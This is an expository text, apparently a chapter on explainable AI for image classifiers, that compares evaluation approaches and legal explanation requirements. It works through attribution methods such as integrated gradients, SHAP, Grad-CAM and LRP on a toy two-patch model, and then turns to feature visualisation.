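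- **Functionally grounded:** no people take part. A computer scores some formal property, such as how few rules a model uses. This is most appropriate after human experiments have shown that the property matters.

The simpler tests are useful only if they predict the results of the more demanding ones. Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed a large table with real tasks as rows, explanation methods as columns, and measured performance in each cell. Researchers could use it to look for the factors that make a method suit a task. But each cell requires a real experiment, and DARPA's programme dropped the common problems that might have filled a small part of the table.

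*Connecting Algorithmic Research and Usage Contexts* (Liao, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) cites a study that found the popular task of predicting a model's output to be a limited guide to success on real tasks. FICO had judged its contest mainly by that prediction task.

Himabindu Lakkaraju's group at Harvard has worked on evaluation without human participants. *OpenXAI* (2022) combines datasets, explanation methods, metrics and leaderboards in one open-source package, so that researchers can compare methods under the same conditions. The group has also studied how often methods disagree about the same prediction, and this work shows why such comparisons are needed. However, a leaderboard ranks methods only by what its metrics measure, so a method could lead on every metric and still not help a doctor.

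The 2017 levels are still in use. *XALIGN* (2026) presents a visual tool for understanding explanations and classes its evaluation as closest to application-grounded, because domain experts interpreted explanations on a real dataset. This is weaker evidence than Doshi-Velez and Kim's example of doctors making diagnoses, because interpreting an explanation is easier than using it to do one's job better.

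In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) want researchers to judge their work by whether it leads to concrete decisions outside interpretability research. They argue that the field mainly lacks evaluation criteria, not methods. By their standard, a heat map that reveals a watermark is valuable if it leads someone to retrain or withdraw the classifier.

### Explanations for a court

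Doshi-Velez also worked with lawyers and cognitive scientists in a group at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society. The group wrote *Accountability of AI Under the Law* (Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues, 2017) soon after Europe's debate over a legal right to explanation.

Explanations take time and money, so society doesn't demand them for every decision. The group found that people generally have to explain a decision when it affects somebody else, when knowing about an error would be useful (for awarding compensation, for example), and when there is reason to suspect an error. The law applies these conditions unevenly. For example, a US judge must explain a criminal sentence, but nobody can make a jury explain why it believed a witness.

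A legal explanation has to answer at least one of three questions: what the main factors in the decision were, whether changing a certain factor would have changed it, or why similar cases got different decisions or different cases the same one. Answering them doesn't require a court to follow every calculation in a model, just as courts don't ask about the neurons in a banker's brain. For example, an investigator can submit the same loan application with only the applicant's race changed and see whether the answer changes, while the company keeps its model secret.

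The group calls the corresponding technical requirement local counterfactual faithfulness. An explanation system produces a simple rule for a given case, and the rule's predictions must match the model's, both for that case and for slightly changed versions of it. A regulator could check how often this holds and require it for a certain proportion of cases.

The method is harder to apply when the sensitive factor isn't an explicit input. A model can reconstruct a person's age or gender from shopping patterns, so removing those facts from the data doesn't guarantee that they won't affect its output. Doshi-Velez and colleagues conclude that developers must be allowed to collect sensitive information to test for its misuse.

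Images pose a further problem because courts use terms like "gender", while the model receives pixels. To test whether a security system discriminates by gender, an investigator would need a second face identical to the first except for gender. Developers can train a system to connect pixels to such terms if they know the terms in advance and have labelled examples. But the parties to a lawsuit often decide which terms are relevant only after the event. The group's conclusion that legal explanations are generally feasible is therefore much more convincing for loan applications than for photographs.

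The group recommends holding AI systems to the same standard of explanation as people for now, and also discusses alternatives such as statistical evidence. Statistics can show that a bank approves too few loans for women even when no single decision looks wrong. But they cannot establish who is to blame for a particular refusal, which may be what a court has to decide.

### One classifier, several good explanations

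The boat classifier shows how much the audience matters:

| Audience | What they have to decide | What a good explanation would tell them |
|---|---|---|
| DARPA's operator | Whether to rely on the classifier | Which photographs it is likely to get wrong |
| IBM's developer | What to repair | Which part of the network or training data is at fault, and whether a correction works |
| IBM's customer | What to do about a rejected photograph | What to change so that the classifier accepts it |
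| Harvard's scientist | Whether a pattern in the photographs is real | Which visual features mark a boat across many similar cases |
| Harvard's court | Whether someone is to blame for an error | Whether the watermark changed this particular answer |

An operator may have seconds to read the explanation, while a scientist may have days. The customer needs to know what he can change himself, so the number of a faulty channel is useless to him, though the developer might want it.

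Liao and colleagues, who included researchers from IBM and Harvard, asked 35 XAI experts and 32 potential users of an investment tool to rate 12 qualities of explanations from 1 to 5. Faithfulness came first overall, and its lead was clearest for auditing, where it scored 4.66. Completeness scored 4.28 for auditing but 3.34 for help with individual decisions. Both groups also wanted explanations to convey the model's uncertainty and the explanation's own limits, but few methods did this.

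The researchers suggest using such ratings as weights. A method that shows similar examples might then score well for individual decisions but poorly for auditing, where an explanation has to cover more of the model.

The samples were small, and participants gave opinions about imagined tasks, none of which was labelling photographs. For judging what a system can and cannot do, they rated ease of understanding slightly above faithfulness, at 4.24 against 4.10. That result needs particular caution, because the engineer in the boat example was making this kind of judgement when an easily understood map misled her.

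## Attribution: which parts of an image produced the answer

Whether the engineer in the boat example notices the watermark depends partly on which attribution method she runs. Dozens of methods exist, and two of them can produce quite different maps for the same photograph and network. Some use the gradients or activations inside the network, while others alter the image and measure how the output changes.

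A model small enough to work out by hand makes it easier to see why the maps differ. Its image has only two patches, with brightness x₁ and x₂, and it computes

f = 1 − max(0, 1 − x₁ − x₂)

The output rises with the total brightness until the total reaches 1, and then stays at 1. For the image (2, 1), the total is 3, so the output is 1. Many methods compare the image with a baseline, a reference input that represents an image with nothing in it. The black image (0, 0) gives an output of 0, which leaves one unit of output to divide between the patches. Either patch alone would have produced that whole unit. The boat classifier would behave in much the same way if the agency printed its watermark in two corners.

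### The plain gradient

Simonyan and colleagues start with a trained network, a photograph *I* and the score *S* for one label. Close to that photograph, they approximate the score with a linear function:

S(I) ≈ w · I + b

Here *w* is the gradient, with one number for each colour value of each pixel, and *b* is a constant. They take the absolute values and keep the largest of each pixel's three, which gives one importance value per pixel. They use the score that goes into the softmax step rather than the probability that comes out, because a probability can also rise when the scores for other labels fall.

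In the two-patch model, the output is flat once the total brightness passes 1, and the input (2, 1) is well beyond that point. Making either patch slightly brighter or darker does not change the output, so the gradient is (0, 0). Researchers call this problem saturation. The zeros correctly describe the effect of tiny changes, but they do not mean that the patches had nothing to do with the output.

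Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, formalised this complaint as a requirement called sensitivity. If an image and its baseline differ in one feature and produce different outputs, that feature must get a non-zero attribution. They show that the gradient fails this requirement on a one-patch version of the same model, f = 1 − max(0, 1 − x). The output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 2, but the gradient at 2 is zero.

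Some researchers multiply each gradient by the pixel's value. In a linear model this gives the pixel's exact contribution to the score, but it doesn't help where the gradient is zero, because the product is also zero. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, point out two side effects. An edge in the photograph can show up in the map even if the gradient has no edge there. And if black is coded as 0, black pixels always get zero, so the map can never highlight a black ball on a white background, even when the classifier correctly recognises the ball.

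### Integrated gradients

The method of integrated gradients gets around saturation by measuring the gradient at many points between the baseline and the image. With a black baseline, a program brightens the whole photograph evenly from black to its normal appearance and computes the gradient at each stage. Sundararajan and colleagues define the attribution of pixel *i* as

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

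where F is the network's output, x is the image, x′ is the baseline and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the image. The integral is the pixel's average gradient along the way, and the first factor is the distance the pixel moved.

In the two-patch model the intermediate images are (2α, α), with a total brightness of 3α. Until α reaches 1/3, the total is below 1 and both gradients are 1. After that, both gradients are 0. The average gradient is therefore 1/3 for each patch. The first patch's brightness changed by 2 and the second's by 1, so integrated gradients give (2/3, 1/3).

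These shares add up to 1, the change in output. This property, called completeness, holds for any network whose output is continuous and has a gradient almost everywhere. On each small step from the baseline, the output changes by the sum, over all pixels, of the gradient times the change in the pixel's value. Adding up these changes gives F(x) − F(x′).

A program can take only a limited number of steps, and Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 are usually enough to come within 5% of the correct total. They advise developers to compare the sum of the attributions with the actual change in output, and to use more steps if the two are not close. In the two-patch model, a program that takes the gradient at the end of each step gives (0.6, 0.3) with 20 steps, which is 10% short, and (0.66, 0.33) with 300.

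Completeness fixes the sum of the attributions but not how it is divided between the patches. If the program had fully brightened the first patch before the second, the first would have raised the output from 0 to 1, giving attributions of (1, 0). The opposite order gives (0, 1). Sundararajan and colleagues prefer the straight path because it is the only single path that always gives equal shares to features that are interchangeable in the model and have equal values. This convention is sensible, but the resulting split is not evidence that the model relied on the first patch twice as much as on the second.

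### Choosing a baseline

Integrated gradients explain only the difference between the image and the baseline, so a different baseline can give a completely different map. Suppose the baseline is a blurred copy of the image, and the blur averages the two patches to (1.5, 1.5). The total is still 3 and the output is still 1. The gradient is zero at every image on the path, so the attributions are (0, 0). The model responds to the total, which the blur preserves, so comparing the two images doesn't reveal it.

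Sundararajan and colleagues therefore recommend a baseline with a score near zero. They add that this isn't sufficient, because a photograph of a microscope could be altered imperceptibly to score zero for "elephant", and an elephant map that used it as the baseline would partly reflect the alteration. They also want the baseline to contain no signal, like a black image or random noise, and they lean towards black because it may show edges more cleanly.

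A black baseline hides black objects, though. A black pixel doesn't change along the path, so its attribution is zero however the network uses it. A white baseline hides white objects in the same way. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of these methods, describes several alternatives. One is the average of the training images, which for ImageNet photographs is a uniform grey. Another, expected gradients, averages the result over many training images used as baselines, so no single colour is hidden. The map then shows what distinguishes this photograph from typical ones, which may not be what the reader wants to know.

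The intermediate images between the baseline and the original can also cause problems. Normal training photographs include few that are 90% black, so training doesn't ensure that the network's gradients are meaningful for such images. Blur Integrated Gradients, a later variant, goes from a heavily blurred photograph to the sharp one. Guided Integrated Gradients chooses its path based on the gradients along the way. Both still satisfy completeness, which again shows that a correct total is weak evidence that the attributions to individual pixels are right.

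### SmoothGrad

Gradient maps of photographs also tend to be speckled, with bright pixels scattered over areas that mean nothing to a person. Smilkov and colleagues looked for the cause by gradually adding a faint noise pattern to a photograph. A person could not see the noise even at full strength, and the network classified every version correctly, but the gradient at a single pixel fluctuated sharply.

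Their remedy is to average the gradients of many noisy copies:

M̂(x) = (1/n) Σ M(x + noise)

M is the gradient map of one copy, *n* is the number of copies, and the noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. "SmoothGrad" recommends setting σ to 10–20% of the range from the darkest to the brightest value, and reports little improvement beyond 50 copies. It also reports that, across 200 inspected images, its maps looked more coherent than those from plain or integrated gradients.

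They made that judgement by eye, and they concede that the speckle could accurately reflect what the network does, since some scattered pixels may really matter. A smoother map is easier to read, which makes it more plausible but not necessarily more accurate.

SmoothGrad doesn't fix saturation either. If brightness in the two-patch model runs from 0 to 2, noise of 15% means σ = 0.3. The noise would have to lower the total from 3 to below 1 to reach the sloping part of the function, which happens in about one in a million copies, so the map is effectively (0, 0). With σ = 2, about 24% of the copies would reach the slope and the map would be roughly (0.24, 0.24), but that much noise would ruin a photograph.

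The noise also creates impossible images, since it can make a white pixel brighter than white. *AdaptGrad* (2024) attributes part of the remaining speckle to these out-of-range values and estimates their share at up to 12.62%.

The name SmoothGrad is used for calculations that can produce different maps. Smilkov and colleagues average the signed gradients, so that positive and negative fluctuations cancel, and take absolute values only for display. Sarpong and Commey take absolute values before averaging, which prevents this cancellation, although they prove that only the signed average is the gradient of a smoothed version of the model. Display choices also affect how the map looks. Smilkov and colleagues cap the top 1% of values because a few extreme pixels can otherwise leave the rest of the map almost black.

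### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) works backwards from the output. The program first assigns the whole output to the neuron that produced it, as that neuron's "relevance". Each neuron then passes its relevance down to the neurons that feed it, in proportion to what they contributed:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (aᵢwᵢⱼ / Σₖ aₖwₖⱼ) Rⱼ

Here aᵢ is the activation of neuron *i* and wᵢⱼ is the weight from *i* to *j*. At the input layer, every pixel has a signed share. The shares add up to the same total in each layer, except for the part assigned to the biases, which are constants that neurons add to their inputs.

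The formula is unstable when contributions nearly cancel. If two neurons contribute 100 and −99, the sum is 1, so they receive 100 and −99 times the relevance of the neuron above. Practitioners therefore modify the rule, for example by adding a small constant to the denominator or treating positive and negative contributions separately. They often apply different rules to different layers, so a reader of an LRP map needs to know which rules produced it.

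One common rule follows positive contributions only. In the two-patch model as written, the output is a constant 1 minus the activation of a hidden neuron, which is 0 for this image. All the relevance goes to the constant, so the patches get (0, 0). Now consider a second network:

g = max(0, x₁ + x₂) − max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1)

Since brightness can't be negative, g equals f for every possible image. For (2, 1), g computes 3 − 2. The only positive contribution comes from the first neuron, which receives all the relevance and splits it two to one, giving (2/3, 1/3).

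So two networks that always give the same answers get different maps. Sundararajan and colleagues call the property that LRP lacks here implementation invariance, and they give their own counterexample. They also show that DeepLIFT lacks this property. DeepLIFT is a related method that replaces each neuron's gradient with the ratio of the change in its output to the change in its input from baseline to image. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) repeats both findings. Sarpong and Commey mark both methods as invariant under standard rules, but the counterexamples are better evidence, because a single one is enough to refute a general claim.

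It's debatable how much this matters. Someone who wants to know how a classifier behaves should object to a map that depends on details with no effect on that behaviour, but a developer who wants to know how this particular network reaches its answer might accept such a map, or even want one.

DeepLIFT does well on the two-patch model. Between the baseline and the image, the hidden neuron's input falls from 1 to −2 and its output from 1 to 0. The output changes by 1/3 as much as the input, so DeepLIFT gives (2/3, 1/3), the same as integrated gradients, in one backward pass instead of dozens. Sarpong and Commey warn that the two methods can give different attributions in networks with attention or skip connections (links that carry a layer's input past it unchanged).

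### Grad-CAM

The maps that look like soft coloured clouds over a photograph usually come from Grad-CAM, a method designed for convolutional networks (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016). Grad-CAM traces the answer back only as far as the last convolutional layer, rather than all the way to the pixels. Channels in that layer respond to things like object parts, and their activations still correspond to positions in the image.

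The program first computes the gradient of the label's score *y* with respect to every activation in that layer. For each channel *k*, it averages the gradients over all *Z* positions to get a weight:

αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂y/∂Aₖ(i, j)

It then adds up the channels' activation maps Aₖ using these weights, and sets negative results to zero:

L = max(0, Σₖ αₖAₖ)

Suppose that for "boat", a channel that responds to hulls has a weight of 0.5 and one that responds to trees has a weight of −0.2. Where their activations are 4 and 1, the map's value is 0.5 × 4 − 0.2 × 1 = 1.8. Where they are 0 and 3, the sum is −0.6 and the map shows 0. Selvaraju and colleagues set negative values to 0 because these probably belong to other objects in the picture.

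The maps are coarse because the layer they come from has few positions, only 14 by 14 in the convolutional classifiers VGG and AlexNet. For a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, each position corresponds to a block of 16 by 16 pixels. The program enlarges the small map by interpolation, which smooths the outlines but adds no detail. A small watermark beside a rope would produce one blob covering both. Earlier layers have finer grids, but Selvaraju and colleagues found that maps from them distinguish much less well between labels.

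Grad-CAM is attractive mainly because it distinguishes between labels. For a photograph of a cat and a dog, it highlights the cat for "tiger cat" and the dog for "boxer". Guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that discards negative values during the backward pass, gives sharp maps that are nearly identical for the two labels. Selvaraju and colleagues multiply the two kinds of map to get fine detail in the right region, but that detail has the weaknesses of guided backpropagation, whose maps barely change when the network's weights are randomised.

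Averaging the gradients can also lose information. If a channel supports the label on the left of the picture and counts equally against it on the right, its weight is zero and it is left out of the map. HiResCAM avoids this by multiplying gradients and activations position by position. Score-CAM uses no gradients. It masks the photograph with each channel's map and measures the resulting score, which requires one run of the network per channel. Saturation also affects Grad-CAM. If the two patches were the two positions of a single channel, its weight would be zero and the map would be blank.

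On small images, Grad-CAM's grid can be too coarse to be useful. Katakam (2026), in *AGOP as Explanation*, tested Grad-CAM on 8-by-8-pixel images, for which the map had only 3 by 3 positions. In three of the four tasks, the map's brightest point never fell on the four-pixel shape that determined the label.

### Covering one part at a time

All the methods described so far need access to the network's gradients or activations. An outside auditor often has only the outputs, which is enough for methods that alter the image.

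Occlusion, which Zeiler and Fergus used on their photograph of a car, is the simplest. A program covers one patch *p* with a neutral colour, runs the network again and records the fall in the score:

φₚ = f(x) − f(x with p covered)

The map therefore shows the measured effect of a real change to the image, without approximating the network. In the two-patch model, covering the first patch leaves (0, 1) and covering the second leaves (2, 0). The output is still 1 in both cases, so occlusion gives attributions of (0, 0), even though covering both patches would lower the output to 0.

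This is a general weakness, since each of two redundant cues hides the importance of the other. Covering patches in pairs would reveal two such cues, but a photograph with 196 patches has 19,110 pairs, and pairs would not be enough if there were three watermarks. A program can instead search for the smallest mask that lowers the score a lot. In the two-patch model, this mask would have to cover both patches.

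Covering part of a photograph also creates an image unlike those the network was trained on. The network may respond to a grey square over a hull as if it were a window, in which case the fall in the score partly measures the effect of the square. Some methods fill the gap with plausible content instead, but a good generator given most of a boat may restore the hull, and the score will hardly change. Occlusion therefore has its own version of the baseline problem, because there is no neutral way to remove something from a photograph.

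### LIME's linear fit

LIME, one of DARPA's examples of model induction, hides many random combinations of regions and fits a simple model to the results. Let zᵢ be 1 if region *i* is visible and 0 if it is hidden. LIME looks for a linear function

g(z) = φ₀ + φ₁z₁ + φ₂z₂ + …

that minimises

Σ π(z) (f(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g)

The weight π(z) is larger for versions that resemble the original image, and Ω is a penalty that keeps the explanation short. The fitted numbers φ₁, φ₂ and so on are the attributions.

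The two-patch image has four versions. The output is 0 when both patches are hidden (the black image) and 1 in the other three cases. If all four versions count equally and there is no penalty, the best fit is φ₁ = φ₂ = 1/2, with φ₀ = 1/4. But LIME is meant to be local, so versions closer to the intact image should count more. With weights of 1 for the intact image, 0.5 for each version with one patch hidden and 0.1 for the black image, the attributions drop to (0.2, 0.2). As the weight of the black image approaches zero, they approach (0, 0), because the other three versions all have the same output.

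The user has to choose how quickly the weights fall, and the model does not determine the right choice. The linear form is also a limitation, because a sum cannot represent that either patch is enough. The equal-weight fit therefore predicts an output of 1.25 for the intact image, when the true value is 1. On photographs, LIME also needs many runs of the network, and a different random sample can give a somewhat different explanation.

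### Shapley values and SHAP

Shapley values come from a 1953 paper on game theory, where they divide a group's winnings among its players. For images, the players are pixels or regions. A program adds them to an empty image in every possible order, records how much the output rises as each one arrives, and averages. In the usual form,

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

where *d* is the number of features, *S* runs over all groups of features that exclude *i*, and v(S) is the output when only the group *S* is present. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the members of *S* come before *i*.

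Two patches can be added in two orders. If the first patch is added first, the output rises from f(0, 0) = 0 to f(2, 0) = 1, and adding the second changes nothing. If the second is added first, the output rises to f(0, 1) = 1, and adding the first changes nothing. Each patch contributes 1 in one order and 0 in the other, so the Shapley values are (1/2, 1/2). The two orders correspond to the two detours that gave (1, 0) and (0, 1) for integrated gradients, and the Shapley values are the average of those two attributions.

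For a given v, this is the only division that meets four conditions. The shares add up to the total, interchangeable features get equal shares, irrelevant features get nothing, and the shares for a sum of two models are the sums of their shares. However, somebody still has to define v, which includes choosing how to handle the missing patches. The program could black them out, fill them from other photographs, or fill them with content that fits the visible patches. Sarpong and Commey think this is often the most important choice in the calculation. The last two options give the same result only if the features are statistically independent, which neighbouring patches of a photograph never are.

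An exact calculation needs the output for all 2^d groups of d features, which Sarpong and Commey consider generally infeasible beyond 20 features. A photograph divided into 196 patches has about 10^59 groups.

SHAP is a family of approximations that Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017. Its best-known member, KernelSHAP, performs the same kind of linear fit as LIME but replaces LIME's weights with

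π(z) = (d − 1) / [C(d, |z|) × |z| × (d − |z|)]

where |z| is the number of visible features and C(d, |z|) is the number of ways to choose them. It also forces the fit to match the output exactly when everything is hidden and when everything is visible. In the two-patch model, this means φ₀ = 0 and φ₁ + φ₂ = 1, and the best fit is (1/2, 1/2). With all possible groups, KernelSHAP gives the exact Shapley values. In practice it uses a small random sample, so its results contain sampling error. GradientSHAP, another member of the family, averages gradients between the image and many baselines, which is cheaper for a network with accessible gradients.

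### RISE's random masks

RISE also hides random parts of the image, but doesn't fit a model. It gives each pixel the average score of the images in which the pixel was visible:

φᵢ = (1/Np) Σ f(masked image) × zᵢ

*N* is the number of masks and *p* is the probability that a pixel is visible. A user needs only the network's outputs and can run many masked images at once.

Suppose each of the two patches is visible half the time. The output is 1 whenever either patch is visible, so each scores 1, and the scores add up to twice the output. A third patch that the model ignored would score 0.75, the average output over the four combinations of the other two. RISE scores are therefore meaningful only relative to one another. Because the masks are random, even two irrelevant pixels may get slightly different scores.

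### What changes for vision transformers

Plain gradients, integrated gradients, SmoothGrad and the methods that alter the image work on a vision transformer without modification, because they need only a score that depends on the pixels. Grad-CAM and LRP need adapting because they rely on the structure of the network.

For Grad-CAM, a user can arrange the 196 lists of numbers that represent the patches into a 14-by-14 grid. The user has to take these lists from before the last self-attention step, because after the last layer only the class token affects the label scores, so the patches' gradients are zero and the map is blank. A bright square is only a rough guide to location, because earlier self-attention steps have already mixed the lists.

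Attention weights can be drawn as a map of the image, but one layer's weights show only how that layer mixed lists that earlier layers had already mixed. Attention rollout combines the layers by averaging each layer's table of attention weights with an identity matrix, which represents the content that each list keeps, and multiplying the results together. The class token's row then has one number for each patch. Rollout does not use the label score, so the same photograph gets the same map for "boat" and for "lighthouse". It also ignores the information in the lists.

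Layer normalisation and attention both cause problems for LRP. Layer normalisation rescales each list of numbers by its own average and spread, so changing one number affects all the others. The attention weights themselves depend on the image. A neuron can then no longer share out its relevance in proportion to fixed contributions, and the totals stop adding up. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) describes the usual solution, which is to treat the averages, spreads and attention weights as constants with the values they had for this photograph. The layers become linear for that image, and the program can pass relevance back through the content that attention moved.

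Such a map shows what information the network moved, but not why it attended there. If a watermark caused the network to attend to the hull, the map could credit the hull and miss the watermark. AttnLRP also sends relevance through the calculation of the attention weights. In a test of its own method on a standard vision transformer, *Playing the Network Backward* reports a localisation score of 0.711 with the attention weights held constant and 0.624 with ordinary gradients through the attention blocks. But localisation scores reward maps that fall on the labelled object, so they would penalise a map that correctly exposed a watermark.

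### Why the answers differ

The methods disagree about the two patches mainly because they answer different questions:

| Method | Result | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (0, 0) | Would a tiny change to this patch alter the output? |
| Occlusion | (0, 0) | Would the output fall if only this patch were missing? |
| Integrated gradients | (2/3, 1/3) | How much of the rise came from this patch as the whole image brightened evenly? |
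| Shapley values | (1/2, 1/2) | How much does this patch add on average, over all orders of adding patches? |
| RISE | (1, 1) | What is the average output when this patch is visible? |

If a classifier relies on watermarks in two corners of an image, occlusion correctly shows that cropping one corner would not fix it. But occlusion is misleading about whether the classifier uses the watermarks at all, and Shapley values are not. Choosing between integrated gradients and Shapley values is harder. Sundararajan and colleagues compare them on a model that outputs the smaller of two values, with an input of (1, 3) and a baseline of (0, 0). Integrated gradients give all the credit to the first value, because raising it would raise the output, while Shapley values split the credit equally. They call a preference for either result "somewhat subjective".

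A pair of numbers, one for each patch, cannot show that either patch alone was enough. The four outputs do show this, because the model gives 0 with neither patch and 1 with either or both. An interaction score also shows it, by subtracting the sum of two features' separate effects from their joint effect. Here the score is 1 − (1 + 1) = −1, a sign of redundancy. Such scores can be computed, but a photograph has too many pairs of pixels to display, and an ordinary heat map leaves interactions out.

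Sarpong and Commey conclude that every attribution depends on choices such as the baseline, the path and the way of hiding features, and that comparing two maps is informative about the model only if those choices match. They propose a ten-item checklist for reporting them. This is good advice, but not all disagreements between maps come from researchers asking different questions. Integrated gradients computed with too few steps are wrong even by the method's own definition, and LRP can produce different maps for two networks that behave identically. A map can also satisfy completeness and the other formal properties and still be misleading, so researchers also test maps against the model itself.

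### Which methods people use now

Most methods in common use date from 2013 to 2017. Sarpong and Commey call integrated gradients the most widely used path method and KernelSHAP the default for models whose gradients are unavailable. For transformers, they describe attention rollout and an adapted form of LRP as standard. Their survey covers 105 works chosen for their role in the theory, and its main search stopped at the end of 2024. It indicates which methods specialists consider important but does not measure how many people use them.

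Katakam's recent experiments use the plain gradient, integrated gradients, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM and one Grad-CAM variant as baselines for a new method. None of these baselines performed best on every task. The rankings deserve little weight because the study is small and some of its overlap scores are negative, which is impossible for a true measure of overlap. The timings are more useful. For a network of moderate size, a plain gradient took about 11 milliseconds per image and Grad-CAM 16, compared with 104 for SmoothGrad with 50 copies and 132 for integrated gradients with 50 steps.

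Some researchers now use attribution methods to study where a network learned what to look for. A map that highlights a zebra's stripes doesn't show this. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (Bacha and George, 2025) traces an answer to regions of particular training photographs. The method calculates how strongly a training photograph influenced the answer, then takes the gradient of that influence with respect to the photograph's pixels. It cleans up the resulting maps using SmoothGrad with 50 copies and 10% noise, the settings its inventors recommended in 2017.

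## Feature visualisation: images made to show what a unit responds to

Suppose a heat map of the boat photograph highlights the corner, and a developer traces the problem to one channel and collects the photographs that activate it most. They all show boats and carry the agency's watermark, so she can't tell which the channel detects. To find out, she can try feature visualisation, in which a program makes a new image and keeps changing it until the channel responds strongly. The result may contain lettering and no boat, which would suggest that the channel detects the watermark.

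Feature visualisation is also called activation maximisation. Erhan, Bengio and others introduced it in 2009, according to the survey *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (2019). It resembles the 1950s experiments in which Hubel and Wiesel showed a cat different images while recording from neurons in its visual cortex, except that a program can calculate which change to the image will raise the response.

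### Climbing the gradient

The network's weights stay fixed, and the program adjusts the pixels:

1. Fill an image with random noise.
2. Run it through the network and read off the unit's activation, a(x).
3. Compute the gradient of that activation with respect to every pixel.
4. Move every pixel a small step in the direction that raises the activation.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the activation reaches a target or the steps run out.

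*Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) writes the fourth step as

x ← x + η ∂a/∂x

where η is the step size. This finds only a local maximum, an image that no small change can improve. A completely different image might activate the unit more, and a different patch of starting noise can lead to a different picture.

Most researchers also subtract a penalty. The program then looks for

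x* = argmax [a(x) − λR(x)]

where R(x), the regulariser, is large for images that look unnatural, and λ sets how much that matters.

Suppose a unit has only two input pixels and computes a = 3x₁ + x₂. Its gradient is always (3, 1), so without a penalty the pixel values would grow forever. With the penalty R = x₁² + x₂² and λ = 1, the gradient of a − λR is (3 − 2x₁, 1 − 2x₂). Starting from (0, 0) with a step size of 0.1, the image goes to (0.3, 0.1), then to (0.54, 0.18), and settles at (1.5, 0.5), which is half the unit's weights. This example doesn't need a search because the two weights can be read directly. The search is useful for a unit in the middle of a deep network, which depends on the pixels through thousands of other units.

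The program can maximise other quantities in the same way, such as a whole channel's average activation or the score for a label. DeepDream maximises the sum of the squares of all the activations in a layer. The gradient of a² is 2a times the gradient of a, so the units that are already most active have the most influence on the next step. If the program starts from a photograph in which a cloud slightly activates some units that respond to dogs, the cloud gradually turns into a dog. The picture shows what the whole layer responds to and does not isolate any one unit.

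### Why the plain method produces noise

Without a regulariser, the method raises the activation steeply, but the image is full of noise and fine, unrecognisable repeating patterns. In *Feature Visualization*, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert trace part of this to layers that skip pixels. Zeiler and Fergus's 7-pixel filters, for example, move 2 pixels at a time, so the pixels along a row alternately fall under four filter positions and three. In two dimensions, some pixels fall under 16 positions and their diagonal neighbours under 9. The gradient tends to be larger at the pixels under 16 positions, so the program changes them more at every step and a checkerboard builds up.

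The patterns also seem closely related to adversarial examples, which are images altered, often imperceptibly, to make a network give the wrong answer. Training on photographs does nothing to stop a unit from responding to patterns that photographs never contain, and an unconstrained search will find those patterns. The noise therefore does show what activates the unit most, but the developer wanted to know what the unit responds to in real pictures. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert say they don't fully understand why the patterns form.

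### Getting a legible picture

The most direct remedy is to penalise differences between neighbouring pixels. In the two-pixel example, subtracting a further 2(x₁ − x₂)² changes the final image from (1.5, 0.5) to (1.1, 0.9), so the contrast between the pixels drops from 1 to 0.2. This helps if the contrast was noise, but if the unit detects edges, the penalty removes most of the contrast it responds to. Blurring the image at every step has the same drawback.

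Random transformations are a gentler method, in which the program slightly shifts, rotates or rescales the image before each step so that only patterns that survive these changes keep growing. If it swaps the two pixels half the time, the average activation is 2x₁ + 2x₂, and with the original penalty the best image is (1, 1), which has no contrast. A pattern that depends on exact alignment gains nothing, while an eye still activates an eye detector after moving a few pixels.

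The program can also adjust waves instead of pixels. A Fourier parameterisation represents the image as a sum of waves, from broad ones that vary slowly across the picture to fine ones that alternate from pixel to pixel. With two pixels there is one broad wave, (1, 1), and one fine wave, (1, −1), and the image (1.5, 0.5) is the first plus half of the second. Photographs have far more energy in broad waves, so the program scales down the fine ones. Under the simple update rule above, halving a wave's scale makes it grow a quarter as fast. Fine detail can still develop if the gradient keeps pointing towards it, so Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert aren't sure that the technique counts as a regulariser. They think their pictures are much better with it, but concede that fair comparisons are hard.

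None of this helps if the unit responds to several different things and the search finds only one. A diversity term makes the program produce several images together and rewards it for making them differ:

C = −Σₐ Σ_b≠a cos(Gₐ, G_b)

Gₐ is a table for image *a* with one entry for each pair of channels, which is the sum of the products of their activations at every position. It shows which patterns occur together but not where. The cosine is 1 when two tables are proportional, so the term pushes the images towards different textures. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune had earlier started the search from different kinds of training photograph, and their *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (2016) shows eight types of image for a single "grocery store" unit.

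A stronger option is to train a second model to generate realistic images and search only among the images it can produce. This gives the most photographic results, but a reader can't easily tell which details came from the network and which from the generator. For the watermark channel, a generator trained on the boat photographs might draw a hull under the lettering even if the channel doesn't respond to hulls.

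### A unit that seemed to detect dogs' heads

Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert worked with GoogLeNet, also known as InceptionV1, a convolutional network that won the ImageNet classification contest in 2014. One of their examples is unit 143 in a middle layer, mixed4a.

For most images in the article, the program took 2,560 steps using the Fourier parameterisation. At each step it shifted the image by up to 16 pixels, changed its size by up to 5%, rotated it by up to 5 degrees and shifted it again by up to 8 pixels. A single search for unit 143 produced a picture with two eyes and, above them, edges that all curved downwards. Someone who saw only this picture might conclude that the unit detects the tops of dogs' heads.

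With the diversity term, some of the images had no eyes, and one had edges that curved upwards. That ruled out the first guess, but the images still shared the texture of fur. The researchers then looked at the photographs that activated the unit, and these broadly supported the new guess that it responds to fur. One showed a spoon with a colour and texture close enough to dog fur to activate the unit.

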